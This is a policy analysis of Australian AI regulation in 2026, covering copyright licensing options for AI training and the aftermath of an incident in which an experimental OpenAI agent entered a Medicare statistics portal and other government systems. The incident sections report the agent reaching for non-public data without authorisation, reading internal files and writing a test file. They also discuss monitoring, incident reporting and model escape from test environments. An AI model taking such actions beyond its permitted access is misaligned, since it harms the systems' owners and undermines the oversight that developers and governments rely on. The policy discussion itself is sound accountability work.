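Technology companies wanted a text and data mining exception, which would let them copy works to train AI. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission proposed one as a new kind of fair dealing, according to Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025). Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* explains that the exception would have let companies train on Australian works without permission or payment.

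Rowland ruled out the copyright exception in October 2025, telling Parliament that the government had "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI" (Rowland 2025, *Questions without notice*). The government rejected the exception again in its response to a Senate inquiry, as quoted in Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). The Productivity Commission has since backed away from the exception too, and now recommends waiting three years before creating any exemption specific to AI.

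The government left open some changes that would make training easier. In *Creators first*, Mallesons questioned how "resolute — and unconditional" the policy was, and thought the consultation might still support a narrower exception. The firm also pointed out that in 2016 the Productivity Commission said copyright reform would help medical and scientific researchers use text and data mining better. Rejecting the exception to protect artists from AI companies also leaves those researchers without it.

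### The options for licensing

The Attorney-General's Department had been consulting a Copyright and AI Reference Group since 2024. After rejecting the exception, Rowland asked the group to discuss a paid licensing framework for AI, how copyright applies to AI-generated material, and cheaper enforcement of small claims. Only the licensing framework would make it easier to train AI models. Cheaper enforcement would help an illustrator who knows that a company has copied her work, but she can seldom find that out unless developers disclose their training data.

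*Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) describes three possible kinds of licence: voluntary, through a collecting society, or statutory. A collecting society licenses the works of many owners together and divides the fees among them. Its licences can be entirely voluntary, or the law can extend them to owners who never joined.

| Form of licence | Who settles the price | How an owner can refuse |
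|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, direct | The owner and the developer | By not signing |
| Voluntary, collective | A society, for owners who opt in | By not opting in |
| Extended collective | A society, for members and non-members | By opting out, if the law allows it |
| Statutory | The parties, or a tribunal if they disagree | Usually impossible |

A direct licence gives a copyright owner the most control. In 2024, for example, HarperCollins offered some authors US$2,500 a book for a three-year training licence, and they could decline. At that price, licensing a million books would cost US$2.5 billion, or US$5 billion if publishers received an equal share. Developers are unlikely to pay that much for everything they use, so direct deals favour large catalogues and works especially valuable for training.

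Artists often don't own the copyright in their work. A newspaper usually owns what its staff journalists write, and a record company may own a singer's recordings. Albanese promised "the artist's control", but a law that protected copyright owners would often give that control to a company. He would need extra rules to guarantee artists a say or a share.

Collective licences reduce the number of negotiations. Copyright Agency (2026), which represents authors and publishers, reported in March that a British scheme for generative AI had begun inviting publishers to opt in. Since May 2025, the agency's own licence for Australian businesses has let staff use news content in prompts to AI tools. That licence covers prompting rather than training, but it shows that a collecting society can sell a licence for AI use without a new law. Artists can choose whether to join such a scheme but cannot set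 their own prices.

Extended collective licensing would cover more works. Once a society represented enough owners in a field, its agreement would also bind those who had not joined. For example, a developer could immediately use the books of a self-published novelist who belongs to no society, and the society would have to find her and pay her. She might earn money that no AI company would otherwise have offered her, but only if she learned that it existed. Screenrights (2025), a society for screen rights, supports this model because it would improve smaller owners' access to licensing. Screenrights also has an interest in the outcome, since the model would give societies a larger role.

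A statutory licence goes furthest, because the law grants permission in return for payment. Australian schools already copy books under this kind of licence, and the Copyright Tribunal can decide the fee if the parties cannot agree. Creators have some reason to fear that Parliament might cap the price, because the Copyright Act limited what commercial radio stations paid for recordings to 1 per cent of their revenue, whatever the recordings were worth to them. A similar cap on AI payments would leave artists with no control over price.

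### The proposals that leaked in September

On 15 September the independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation document, *AI on Australian Terms*. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the document's two options. Under the first, a company that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material whose owners had not protected it. Under the second, which resembles extended collective licensing, societies would grant access to the works of members and non-members in their industry. Under both options, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work.

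Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That fairly describes the first option for people outside the deals, whose work a company could apparently use without paying them. It is less fair to the second, under which a society would collect money for non-members. Neither option matches what Albanese promised in July, because an artist who did nothing would lose control of both the use and the price, though the government can say that neither is the free exception it rejected in 2025.

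Opting out also has practical limits. A photographer can block AI companies' software from her own website, but not from every news site, fan page and online shop that displays her pictures. If a company has already trained a model on them, blocking its software later does not undo that training. An opt-out would need to apply to the work wherever it appeared, perhaps through a public register that developers had to check.

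The proposals may not solve the developers' problem. As Information Age describes it, the first option covers Australian material, but a company training in Australia would copy far more material from overseas and would need permission for that too. Extending the scheme to foreign works would help the developers, but it would draw many more opponents.

### The creators' case

The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music, publishing and news interests, argues in a letter to Albanese that creators need the right to refuse because it gives them bargaining power. A company that can use a work without the owner's agreement has little reason to improve its offer. The group also argues that AI products compete with the works used to train them. Few other licensees use a work to replace the person who licensed it, but a composer might receive a small fee for her music and then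 lose commissions to a model trained on it.

The music industry says it is ready to license its work to AI companies. After the July speech, Annabelle Herd, the head of the recording industry's association, told them to "get on with licensing" (Jenke, 2026, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*). Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, said, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price". But according to APRA AMCOS, no major AI platform has asked for an Australian licence in four years. Dundas Lawyers report, however, that some Australian businesses have negotiated training licences or are doing so.

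Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025) says that the market has not failed, despite the lack of requests for licences. A simpler explanation than market failure is that the large developers can train in the United States, where they may not need a licence, so they have had no reason to buy one. In that case, a compulsory scheme would lower the price of training in Australia in the hope of bringing business from elsewhere, rather than fix a market failure.

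The coalition warns that the proposals would break Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and several copyright treaties. Since 2019, the EU has let companies mine copyrighted works unless owners opt out, so a scheme with an opt-out does not obviously breach those treaties. The objection to a fund that pays only Australians is stronger, because the treaties generally require countries to treat foreign owners equally. The coalition's warning that other countries could bar models trained in Australia under weaker rules seems exaggerated, since Europeans already use American models whose developers trained them on unlicensed books.

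Creators also have concerns that licensing would not address. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, warns that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright, which expires and usually requires an identifiable author. If the law did not recognise a community as the owner of an old story, the community could not refuse a company permission to use it. Despite the article's title, Parliament has not yet passed any new copyright law for AI.

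### The developers' case

A frontier model may be trained on hundreds of millions of documents, many by people who never thought about licensing them. If a developer spent $10 of staff time finding the owner of each of 100 million documents, it would spend $1 billion before paying any licence fees. If it then licensed 95 per cent of them, it could still be sued over the other five million. Voluntary deals with publishers and record companies cannot remove that risk, because those companies cannot license works whose rights belong to others.

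The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2025) argues that clear rules would help local research and businesses and attract global investment, and it accepts that copyright owners should receive fair compensation. Small Australian companies have the most to gain, since they may not be able to move their training to the United States as easily as OpenAI can. The Business Council of Australia, in its *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI*, prefers voluntary deals with a right to opt out.

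Anna-Maria Arabia of the Australian Council on AI Strategy and others consider licensing the main barrier to local training. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told *The Australian* in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia until it gets past the "gating problem" of copyright. *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (Australasian Lawyer, July 2026) reported that a politician had called Anthropic's proposal a "dirty deal". *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) found Labor split over trading copyright for data centres.

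The companies also proposed a fund for creative workers, described in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026), which reports that Anthropic wanted to be able to train lawfully in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange. Copyright owners from Australia and overseas replied in the *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026) that the scheme was "simply a TDM exception by another name". A fund could pay artists, but it would not let them refuse the use of their work for training, and its size would depend on what the companies and the government agreed.

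The developers are probably right that copyright blocks frontier training in Australia, but they have not shown that it blocks investment in general. In September, without any change to the law, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, for part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland's Western Downs. The company is expected to run its Claude models there and train them elsewhere. If changing the law would mainly bring in training, the government should compare the cost to creators with the value of that training, not with the value of every data centre the companies might build.

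### Would a local rule protect works used overseas?

According to The Guardian, Stephen King of the Productivity Commission said in 2025 that Australian creators were not getting paid when companies used their work for training overseas. This is the central weakness of the current law, and strict rules on local training would not fix it. A company could copy an Australian novel in California, train a model there and sell it to Australians, and the novelist would have to rely on American law.

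This also limits how much creators could earn from a purely local rule. In a hypothetical case, a developer that would save $200 million by training in Australia instead of its next-best location would pay up to that amount for the necessary licences. If copyright owners asked for $250 million, the developer would train overseas, and they would receive nothing from the Australian scheme. The actual limit is probably low because training is so easy to move.

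A strict rule would still stop companies from using Australia as a place to copy cheaply, a danger the musician Paul Dempsey raised when he warned of a "laundering haven" for AI in The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’* (2026). It would also preserve the value of licences that Australian businesses are already buying. But it could not fulfil Albanese's broader promise that no company should train on Australian work without the artist's control.

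The government could get closer to that promise by regulating the sale of models instead of their training. The EU requires developers that sell general-purpose models there to respect copyright owners' opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data, and it intends these duties to apply wherever the training took place. Australia took a similar approach to news in 2021, when it used a bargaining code to press Google and Meta to pay publishers because they served Australian users, regardless of where their computers were. Both companies signed deals, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew them, which shows that it can be hard to keep a foreign company paying.

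A more modest option is Copyright Agency's suggestion that government departments buy only AI products built from legally sourced content. This would apply to models trained in California as well as Sydney. However, "legally sourced" would have to mean more than legal where the model was trained, or a company could comply by relying on American fair use.

### No decision since November

On 24 November the federal parliamentary committee on AI recommended making it "easier and fairer" for AI companies to pay creators, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. It also wanted developers to be open about their training data. According to Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, the committee did not say how the payment mechanism would work. The committee limited the recommendation to companies that train large language models in Australia. Read literally, this excludes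 models trained overseas and perhaps systems that generate only music or images.

Both major parties support the recommendation. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the music industry remains opposed to any changes. But APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomes the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Both sides can find something to like because the committee backed control and payment without choosing between an opt-in and an opt-out. The Coalition supports payment but may still vote against the leaked proposals, which Cash attacked in September.

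On 20 November, Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action over AI training against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal notes that a payment scheme assumes companies can train if they pay, while a class action would claim that they should not have trained without consent. The two could coexist if the scheme applied only to future training. The claimants would probably have to show that copying took place in Australia, or persuade a court that a model trained overseas infringes copyright when supplied in Australia.

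In early December the government was still consulting, and Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027. Copyright could be included in the same bill as the data centre rules or in a separate one. If the government separates them, Parliament could approve the data centre rules before it decides whether companies may copy the works they need to train models there.

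## The Medicare portal breach and the review that followed

On 19 June 2026, nearly a month before Prime Minister Albanese announced the AI Standards in a July speech, an AI agent run by OpenAI entered a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as browsing websites and running commands, without a person approving each one. Neither Albanese nor Services Australia, which runs the website, knew about the breach at the time of the speech. The speech promised no legal duties on security, but by November the government was promising several, with a regulator to enforce them.

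### From June to November

OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then entered Services Australia's portal. Information Age based its chronology on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November.

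| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its system and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency | 88 |
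| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | The government commissions a rapid review | 97 |
| 10 November | The government releases the recommendations and announces a regulator | 144 |

Albanese has given the date of the breach as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI found the incident while looking back over billions of training and evaluation runs, so apparently no one had acted on its monitoring in June. It told Australia 29 days after finding the incident. Its email, sent at 2.42 am to an inbox where the public can report security flaws, called the incident a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on Friday afternoon, and began testing the claim on Monday.

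*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported on 24 September that Albanese had complained about how long OpenAI took. The complaint is fair, but his own government was slow too. His office heard about the breach after 92 days, nine of which passed after OpenAI's email arrived. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to study this kind of behaviour, waited just as long. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

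### What the agent reached

News reports disagree about what kind of system this was. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) calls it a "Medicare database". The Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes it as a health department website, and Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) as a data portal. The Prime Minister's media release lists the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal among the "government websites" the agent infiltrated, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). "Portal" and "website" are therefore both accurate, but "database" is misleading because it suggests that the agent reached patients' records.

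iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported in September that the agent had accessed "public and non-public files". Services Australia said the agent also wrote files to an internal server. In its email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept its access.

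On 10 November Albanese said there was a clear indication that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details, though an investigation was continuing. The Associated Press reports that the information taken from the portal has since become public, which would be more likely for unpublished statistics than for medical records. So the harm to privacy seems to have been minor, as Albanese said.

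These assurances are mainly about the portal. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that the agent also accessed three other government systems in June.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI described the agent as an experimental model that it used only in-house, for training and testing, and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It said the model had acted without the company's authorisation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). This is a reasonable response to the suggestion that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into a government system, but it does little to defend the company's precautions, since OpenAI chose to let a model with fewer safeguards act on the open internet.

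On 29 September OpenAI apologised for the breach and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to the federal parliamentary inquiry into AI. After the November announcement, a spokesperson told the *Australian Financial Review* that the company would work with the government on the legislation and was still examining the breach internally.

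### What existing law required

Australia already had several laws on reporting breaches, but they mostly put the duty on the organisation that suffers the breach. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber attacks on their own systems, within 12 hours for the most serious. Since 2025, many businesses that pay a ransom to hackers have had to report the payment within 72 hours.

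None of these duties clearly applied to OpenAI. It did not hold the data or operate the portal, and nobody paid a ransom. It seems to have had no specific legal duty to tell Australia anything, so the September email was probably voluntary.

Government security policy requires federal agencies to report significant cyber incidents to the Signals Directorate, and Services Australia did so on the day it confirmed the problem. The Privacy Act also required it to assess within 30 days any suspected breach of personal information that might cause serious harm. If no personal information was involved, it did not have to notify any patients.

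The agency's record on such duties was already weak. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a 2023 internal audit found the agency was missing the 30-day deadline. In 2024 auditors judged its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The national auditor, ANAO, later reached the same verdict on its management of clients' privacy. These findings make it harder to blame the whole episode on OpenAI, though they do not explain the June breach.

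The ANAO's privacy audit also nearly identified the legal gap. Andrew Wallace MP's statement *Albanese government failing to protect personal data* draws on the audit to point out that outside organisations need not tell Services Australia about breaches involving its data. OpenAI's position was different because its own agent caused the breach. But in both cases, Services Australia relies on another party to tell it what happened, and that party has no legal duty to do so.

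The criminal law has a separate gap. Australia's main unauthorised access offence requires a person to intend to access restricted data and to know they don't have permission. A model cannot commit the offence because it is not a legal person. A company can generally be convicted only if prosecutors can attribute that intent and knowledge to it, which would be difficult when the company says its model acted against its wishes. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and The Guardian reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalty.

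### How the government reviewed the incident

PM&C's *Terms of Reference* set five subjects for the review: reporting requirements, coordination within government, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing law, and the security of government networks. The department led the work with the Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Several of these bodies had handled the incident, so the review was not independent.

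The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) was fairly critical of the government in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*. It concluded that procedures designed for malicious attacks did not suit this kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider the consequences for policy and regulation early enough. PM&C called OpenAI's cooperation constructive after the first contact but judged the timing and method of that contact inadequate. It expects more incidents, citing later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about similar cases abroad.

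The government released only the review's recommendations on 10 November, but PM&C has since published the review itself. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. The main ones are grouped here by subject, and most of them need no new law.

| Subject | Main recommendations | Legislation or administration? |
|---|---|---|
| Work with AI companies | Exchange more information and explore staff secondments; encourage companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia | Administration |
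| Incident reporting | Consider mandatory reports with deadlines; explore protections for those who report incidents and near misses | Legislation for a duty, and probably for the protections |
| Criminal law | Consider penalties for egregious non-compliance and a "failure to prevent" offence | Legislation |
| AI Safety Institute | Consider what capacity it needs for research and testing | Administration and funding |
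| Crisis planning | Examine how AI affects the hazards in national crisis plans; report by the end of 2026 | Administration |
| Government systems | Train staff, strengthen basic defences and connect fewer systems to the internet | Administration and funding |

The government started some of the administrative work before the review finished. In late September it ordered departments to urgently check the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). These checks may do more to prevent another breach than any reporting duty, because a secure website would keep out both misbehaving AI agents and human hackers.

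The government committed itself to less than the headlines suggested when it accepted the recommendations. Under the recommendation on reporting, it only has to "consider" a duty, and EconoTimes notes that this creates no rule and sets no start date. The government could consider the idea, reject it and still have done what it accepted. Albanese made a firmer promise in a separate announcement that day, when he said the law would require rapid notification.

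### What a reporting duty would have to cover

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the day its security team recorded the incident, and that day was 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before that would have passed anyway, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty beside it. Otherwise, companies that monitor their agents poorly will find fewer incidents to report.

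The law would also need a threshold for reporting. The review calls for reports to cover "misaligned behaviour", which the Associated Press explains as behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Much of this is trivial, such as a model ignoring an instruction to keep an answer short. If a company ran a billion tests and one in a million produced an unintended action, it would have to file 1,000 reports. The serious ones could easily get lost, as OpenAI's email nearly did. A rule limited to actions affecting someone else's systems would be much easier to manage.

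Near misses are harder to deal with. Officials could have learned from the agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare that it was looking for non-public health data, but a duty to report only successful breaches would not have covered that attempt. The review suggests encouraging disclosure of near misses with protections like the existing "limited use" rules. Under those rules, regulators generally cannot take action against a company using what it tells the Signals Directorate about a cyber attack.

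Companies would probably report more under such protections, but the government also wants to punish serious failures. It could encourage reporting and still punish those failures by protecting the contents of reports made promptly, while leaving regulators free to gather their own evidence. A company that reported late could lose the protection.

### Whether the failure should be a crime

The "failure to prevent" offence would apply where a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent ...". Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the model to cause harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, although under that offence the company has to prove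 that it had adequate procedures.

It is hard to decide what steps are reasonable when developers cannot fully predict what their models will do. A court might look at industry practice, but that would be a low standard if the whole industry were careless. Detailed safety rules would help, because a company that ignored them would find it hard to argue that it had acted reasonably.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because, he argues, the companies are almost too rich to fine. The proposed offence would not necessarily do this, because it targets companies, which cannot be imprisoned and would usually be fined instead. The other option, criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, could apply to executives if Parliament wrote the law that way.

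### What the breach changed

The September consultation already included mandatory incident reporting, before the review had recommended anything, so the proposal did not originate with the breach. But the breach made the case for it much stronger, because ministers could now point to a company that had known about an intrusion for at least 29 days and told nobody in the government.

The regulator was new in November. In July Albanese had relied on conditions of approval to enforce the rules for data centres. Those conditions would have been useless against OpenAI's agent, because it could reach an Australian website without using a data centre in Australia. The Associated Press presents the regulator as a response to the breach, which is probably right, although the government may have been moving towards one anyway. The breach also put criminal penalties on the agenda.

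The review gives one reason to keep pursuing the July plan as well. It recommends attracting AI companies' research and training to Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. Anna-Maria Arabia of the Australian Council on AI Strategy goes further and argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain. A company with staff and property in the country is easier to penalise. But OpenAI still waited, even though it already wanted Australian customers and government goodwill in June.

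Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. OpenAI's 29-day delay would be hard to defend under any duty to notify quickly. Whether the intrusion itself would have been unlawful depends on what precautions the bill requires before a company gives an experimental agent access to the internet.

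## Safety duties for frontier AI companies and the new regulator

On 10 November 2026 Albanese said the planned law would set safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models, and create a regulator to enforce them. The duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). A company could therefore be subject to them without building or training anything in the country, whereas in July nearly every duty had depended on where a company put its computers.

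News reports differ on how firmly the government committed to the duties. Xinhua reported that the standards will require companies to meet them, while Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, said the government "would consider" them. Both could be right, because Albanese has clearly committed to a law but the content of each duty is still undecided. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted that the government had set no date for introducing the law.

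### The six duties

Bot Mutiny lists the duties in the first column of this table. The other columns are illustrations, because no bill yet defines what a company would have to do.

| Proposed duty | What a company might do | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Protect model files from theft; limit what experimental agents can reach online | Access logs, network settings, results of test break-ins |
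| Identify and manage serious risks | Test models for dangerous abilities; decide what would stop a release | Test results and signed release decisions |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Monitor agents and report through an official channel | Times of the first alert and the notice |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Give outside experts access for testing | Access agreements, the experts' reports, the company's replies |
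| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Publish its rules for testing and release, then follow them | Dated versions and evidence that staff complied |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Change its practices when the rules change | A compliance plan with dates |

The security duty is the most relevant to the June incident, in which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI could have let the agent visit only approved websites, or used software to stop it when it tried to go elsewhere. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry into AI that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

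The words "all stages of development" matter because the agent was an in-house model that OpenAI had not released. If the bill applied only to products on sale, it would not cover the kind of model that prompted it. The government also has to say how strong the controls must be. Precautions that keep out ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service, which costs far more to protect against.

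A loosely worded duty to manage risks would be easy to satisfy, because a company could write down a risk, accept it and carry on. Suppose a developer finds that its agent escapes from a test environment once in every 10,000 runs, or 100 times in a million. The law would have to specify whether the company may decide for itself that this is acceptable. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, which Australia's plan also leaves undefined.

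"Rapidly" is no more precise. A deadline in hours or days would partly fix this, but the bill must also define when the reporting period begins. If it begins when an employee first suspects an incident, companies will send many false alarms. If it begins when the company has confirmed that the incident was serious, a slow internal investigation can postpone the deadline for weeks. A reasonable compromise is to require a short first notice soon after the company has good grounds for suspicion, followed by a full report.

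The law should also specify where companies send the notice and what it must contain. OpenAI sent its September warning to a public inbox for security flaws, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company used AI to help write it. A useful notice would give the time of the incident, the systems the model reached, what the model read or changed, and whether it still had access. Officials would also need to monitor the channel at night and on weekends, or a 72-hour deadline for the company would achieve little.

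### Who would test the models

Independent evaluation could become the most demanding duty or a formality, and reports differ on who would do it. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* refers to "third-party model evaluation", which suggests outside firms. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials said the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The second account is more specific, though the institute could still hire firms to do some of the work.

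A testing firm that a developer selects and pays has a reason to keep its client happy, a long-standing problem in financial auditing. A government testing body doesn't depend on the developer for income, but it has to find staff who could earn much more at the companies they test. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked for clear capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan.

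The institute's workload could be considerable. If five companies each released four major models a year, and each evaluation occupied a team for six weeks, the institute would need 120 team-weeks a year. That is nearly three teams working full-time, not counting the time needed to investigate incidents or retest updated models. If Australia shared results with Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models, it would need to run fewer tests of its own and could concentrate on questions other governments had not studied.

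Evaluators' findings depend on how much access the company gives them. A tester who only types questions into a finished chatbot may never learn what the model does with its safeguards switched off, or with hours to work on a task. Access to training records and internal versions reveals more but also exposes valuable secrets. The government has not said how much access it wants, or whether a company would have to provide it before releasing a model.

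The federal parliamentary committee on AI suggested two stronger arrangements in October. The first was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. An on-site inspector might have learned of the June breach in August, when OpenAI recorded it, without waiting for the company to write. But Australia would need a company's consent, or strong leverage over its business, to put an inspector in a San Francisco office.

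The committee's second suggestion was to require developers that train new models in Australia to give security agencies early access to those models. Developers now train their frontier models elsewhere, so this condition would provide little access at first, and it could give them another reason not to train in Australia. Attaching the condition to sales in Australia would cover far more models.

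Neither arrangement determines what happens after a bad result. The government could require the developer to fix the fault, delay the release or publish the finding. If it requires none of these, a company could comply fully with the duty by allowing the evaluation, then release the model even if it fails.

### Published frameworks and changing rules

In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several large developers already publish one. If publication were compulsory, the others would have to do so too, and outsiders could compare what each company promised with what it did.

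However, a company writes its own framework and can usually rewrite it. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that fears losing customers to careless competitors has an understandable reason to do this, but one developer's lower standard can then spread to others. A duty to publish frameworks would make such changes visible but would not prevent them.

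If the law enforces whatever companies write in their frameworks, penalties could also encourage vague promises, because a promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a model reaches a specific score. The government could avoid this by setting minimum content for every framework, including measurable limits.

The last duty, to respond to updated standards and rules, differs from the others because companies have to obey new laws anyway. Its value may be that it lets the government keep the details in rules that ministers can change without a new Act, which suits a technology that changes within months. But it also means that companies cannot know today what they will have to do in 2029, and that a rule could put an existing model in breach on the day it takes effect. A transition period would help with models that a company runs on its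 own servers, but not with models whose files are already public, because no one can recall every copy.

In its final report, published on 24 November, the parliamentary committee called for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. This would be a sensible check if ministers write most of the rules.

### The regulator's powers and penalties

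Information Age reports that the regulator could enforce "significant penalties" against companies that breach their safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government quickly. The government has not said how large the penalties would be, whether the regulator would be a separate agency, who would appoint its head, or whether the regulator could search premises and demand documents.

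The size of the fines will largely determine whether the biggest companies take them seriously. California can fine a developer up to US$1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law. A company with annual revenue of US$30 billion earns that in about 18 minutes. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3 per cent would be US$900 million, or 11 days' revenue.

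Australia already has large penalties in related fields. A company that seriously breaches the Privacy Act can face a penalty of up to the greatest of $50 million, three times the benefit it gained or, if a court cannot work out that benefit, 30 per cent of its Australian turnover during the breach. Using the same formula for AI safety would not be radical, but $50 million could become the effective limit, because an AI company may gain nothing measurable from a safety failure and its Australian turnover may be small compared with its worldwide revenue.

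Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are almost too rich to fine. His argument is stronger for fixed fines, which a company can treat as a cost of doing business, than for fines set as a share of worldwide turnover. The EU has only been able to fine AI developers as a share of turnover since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

Fines also come after the harm. The British committee's list includes a "power to stop", which would let a regulator halt a dangerous release or training run. Albanese's six duties do not include this power, but the bill might still give it to the regulator, perhaps through court orders, as with other Australian regulators. Without it, a regulator that learned of a dangerous model's upcoming release could only warn the company and prepare a case. The government could limit the power to urgent cases and let companies appeal quickly, since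 an unjustified halt could cost a developer a great deal.

The six duties also omit the British list's protection for whistleblowers and its stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's files for anyone to download. Whistleblowers may be the regulator's best source on a company that hides incidents. The rapid review after the Medicare breach suggested protecting disclosures by "AI developers and others", which could include employees if the government interprets the phrase broadly.

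### The AI Safety Institute and existing regulators

The institute seems to test models, while the regulator decides what to do about the results. This lets technical staff report what they find without having to prove a breach in court, and enforcement officials don't need to build a second laboratory. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the institute also has a research partnership with the national science agency, CSIRO, that includes work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

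The new role could still damage the institute's relations with companies. Developers share information with safety institutes partly because the institutes cannot punish them. If the institute's test results can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will want to control what testers see. PM&C's rapid review calls for both close cooperation and accountability, and says developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do. The government could preserve some cooperation by separating voluntary research from compulsory evaluation and setting different rules for what the institute may pass to the regulator from each. But that separation would be awkward if researchers found something dangerous.

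The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) also gave the institute the job of publishing research for industry, academics and the public. Publishing results would help outsiders judge whether the duties work. But some results would be unsafe to publish, such as a method for making a model attack computer networks. The bill should therefore specify who decides what stays secret, preferably someone other than the company being evaluated.

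Existing regulators would continue to enforce their own laws. The privacy commissioner would still investigate if an AI agent took patients' records, and the consumer regulator could still act against a developer that made false claims about safety. Home Affairs already administers security rules for critical infrastructure. One incident could easily involve all three as well as the AI regulator.

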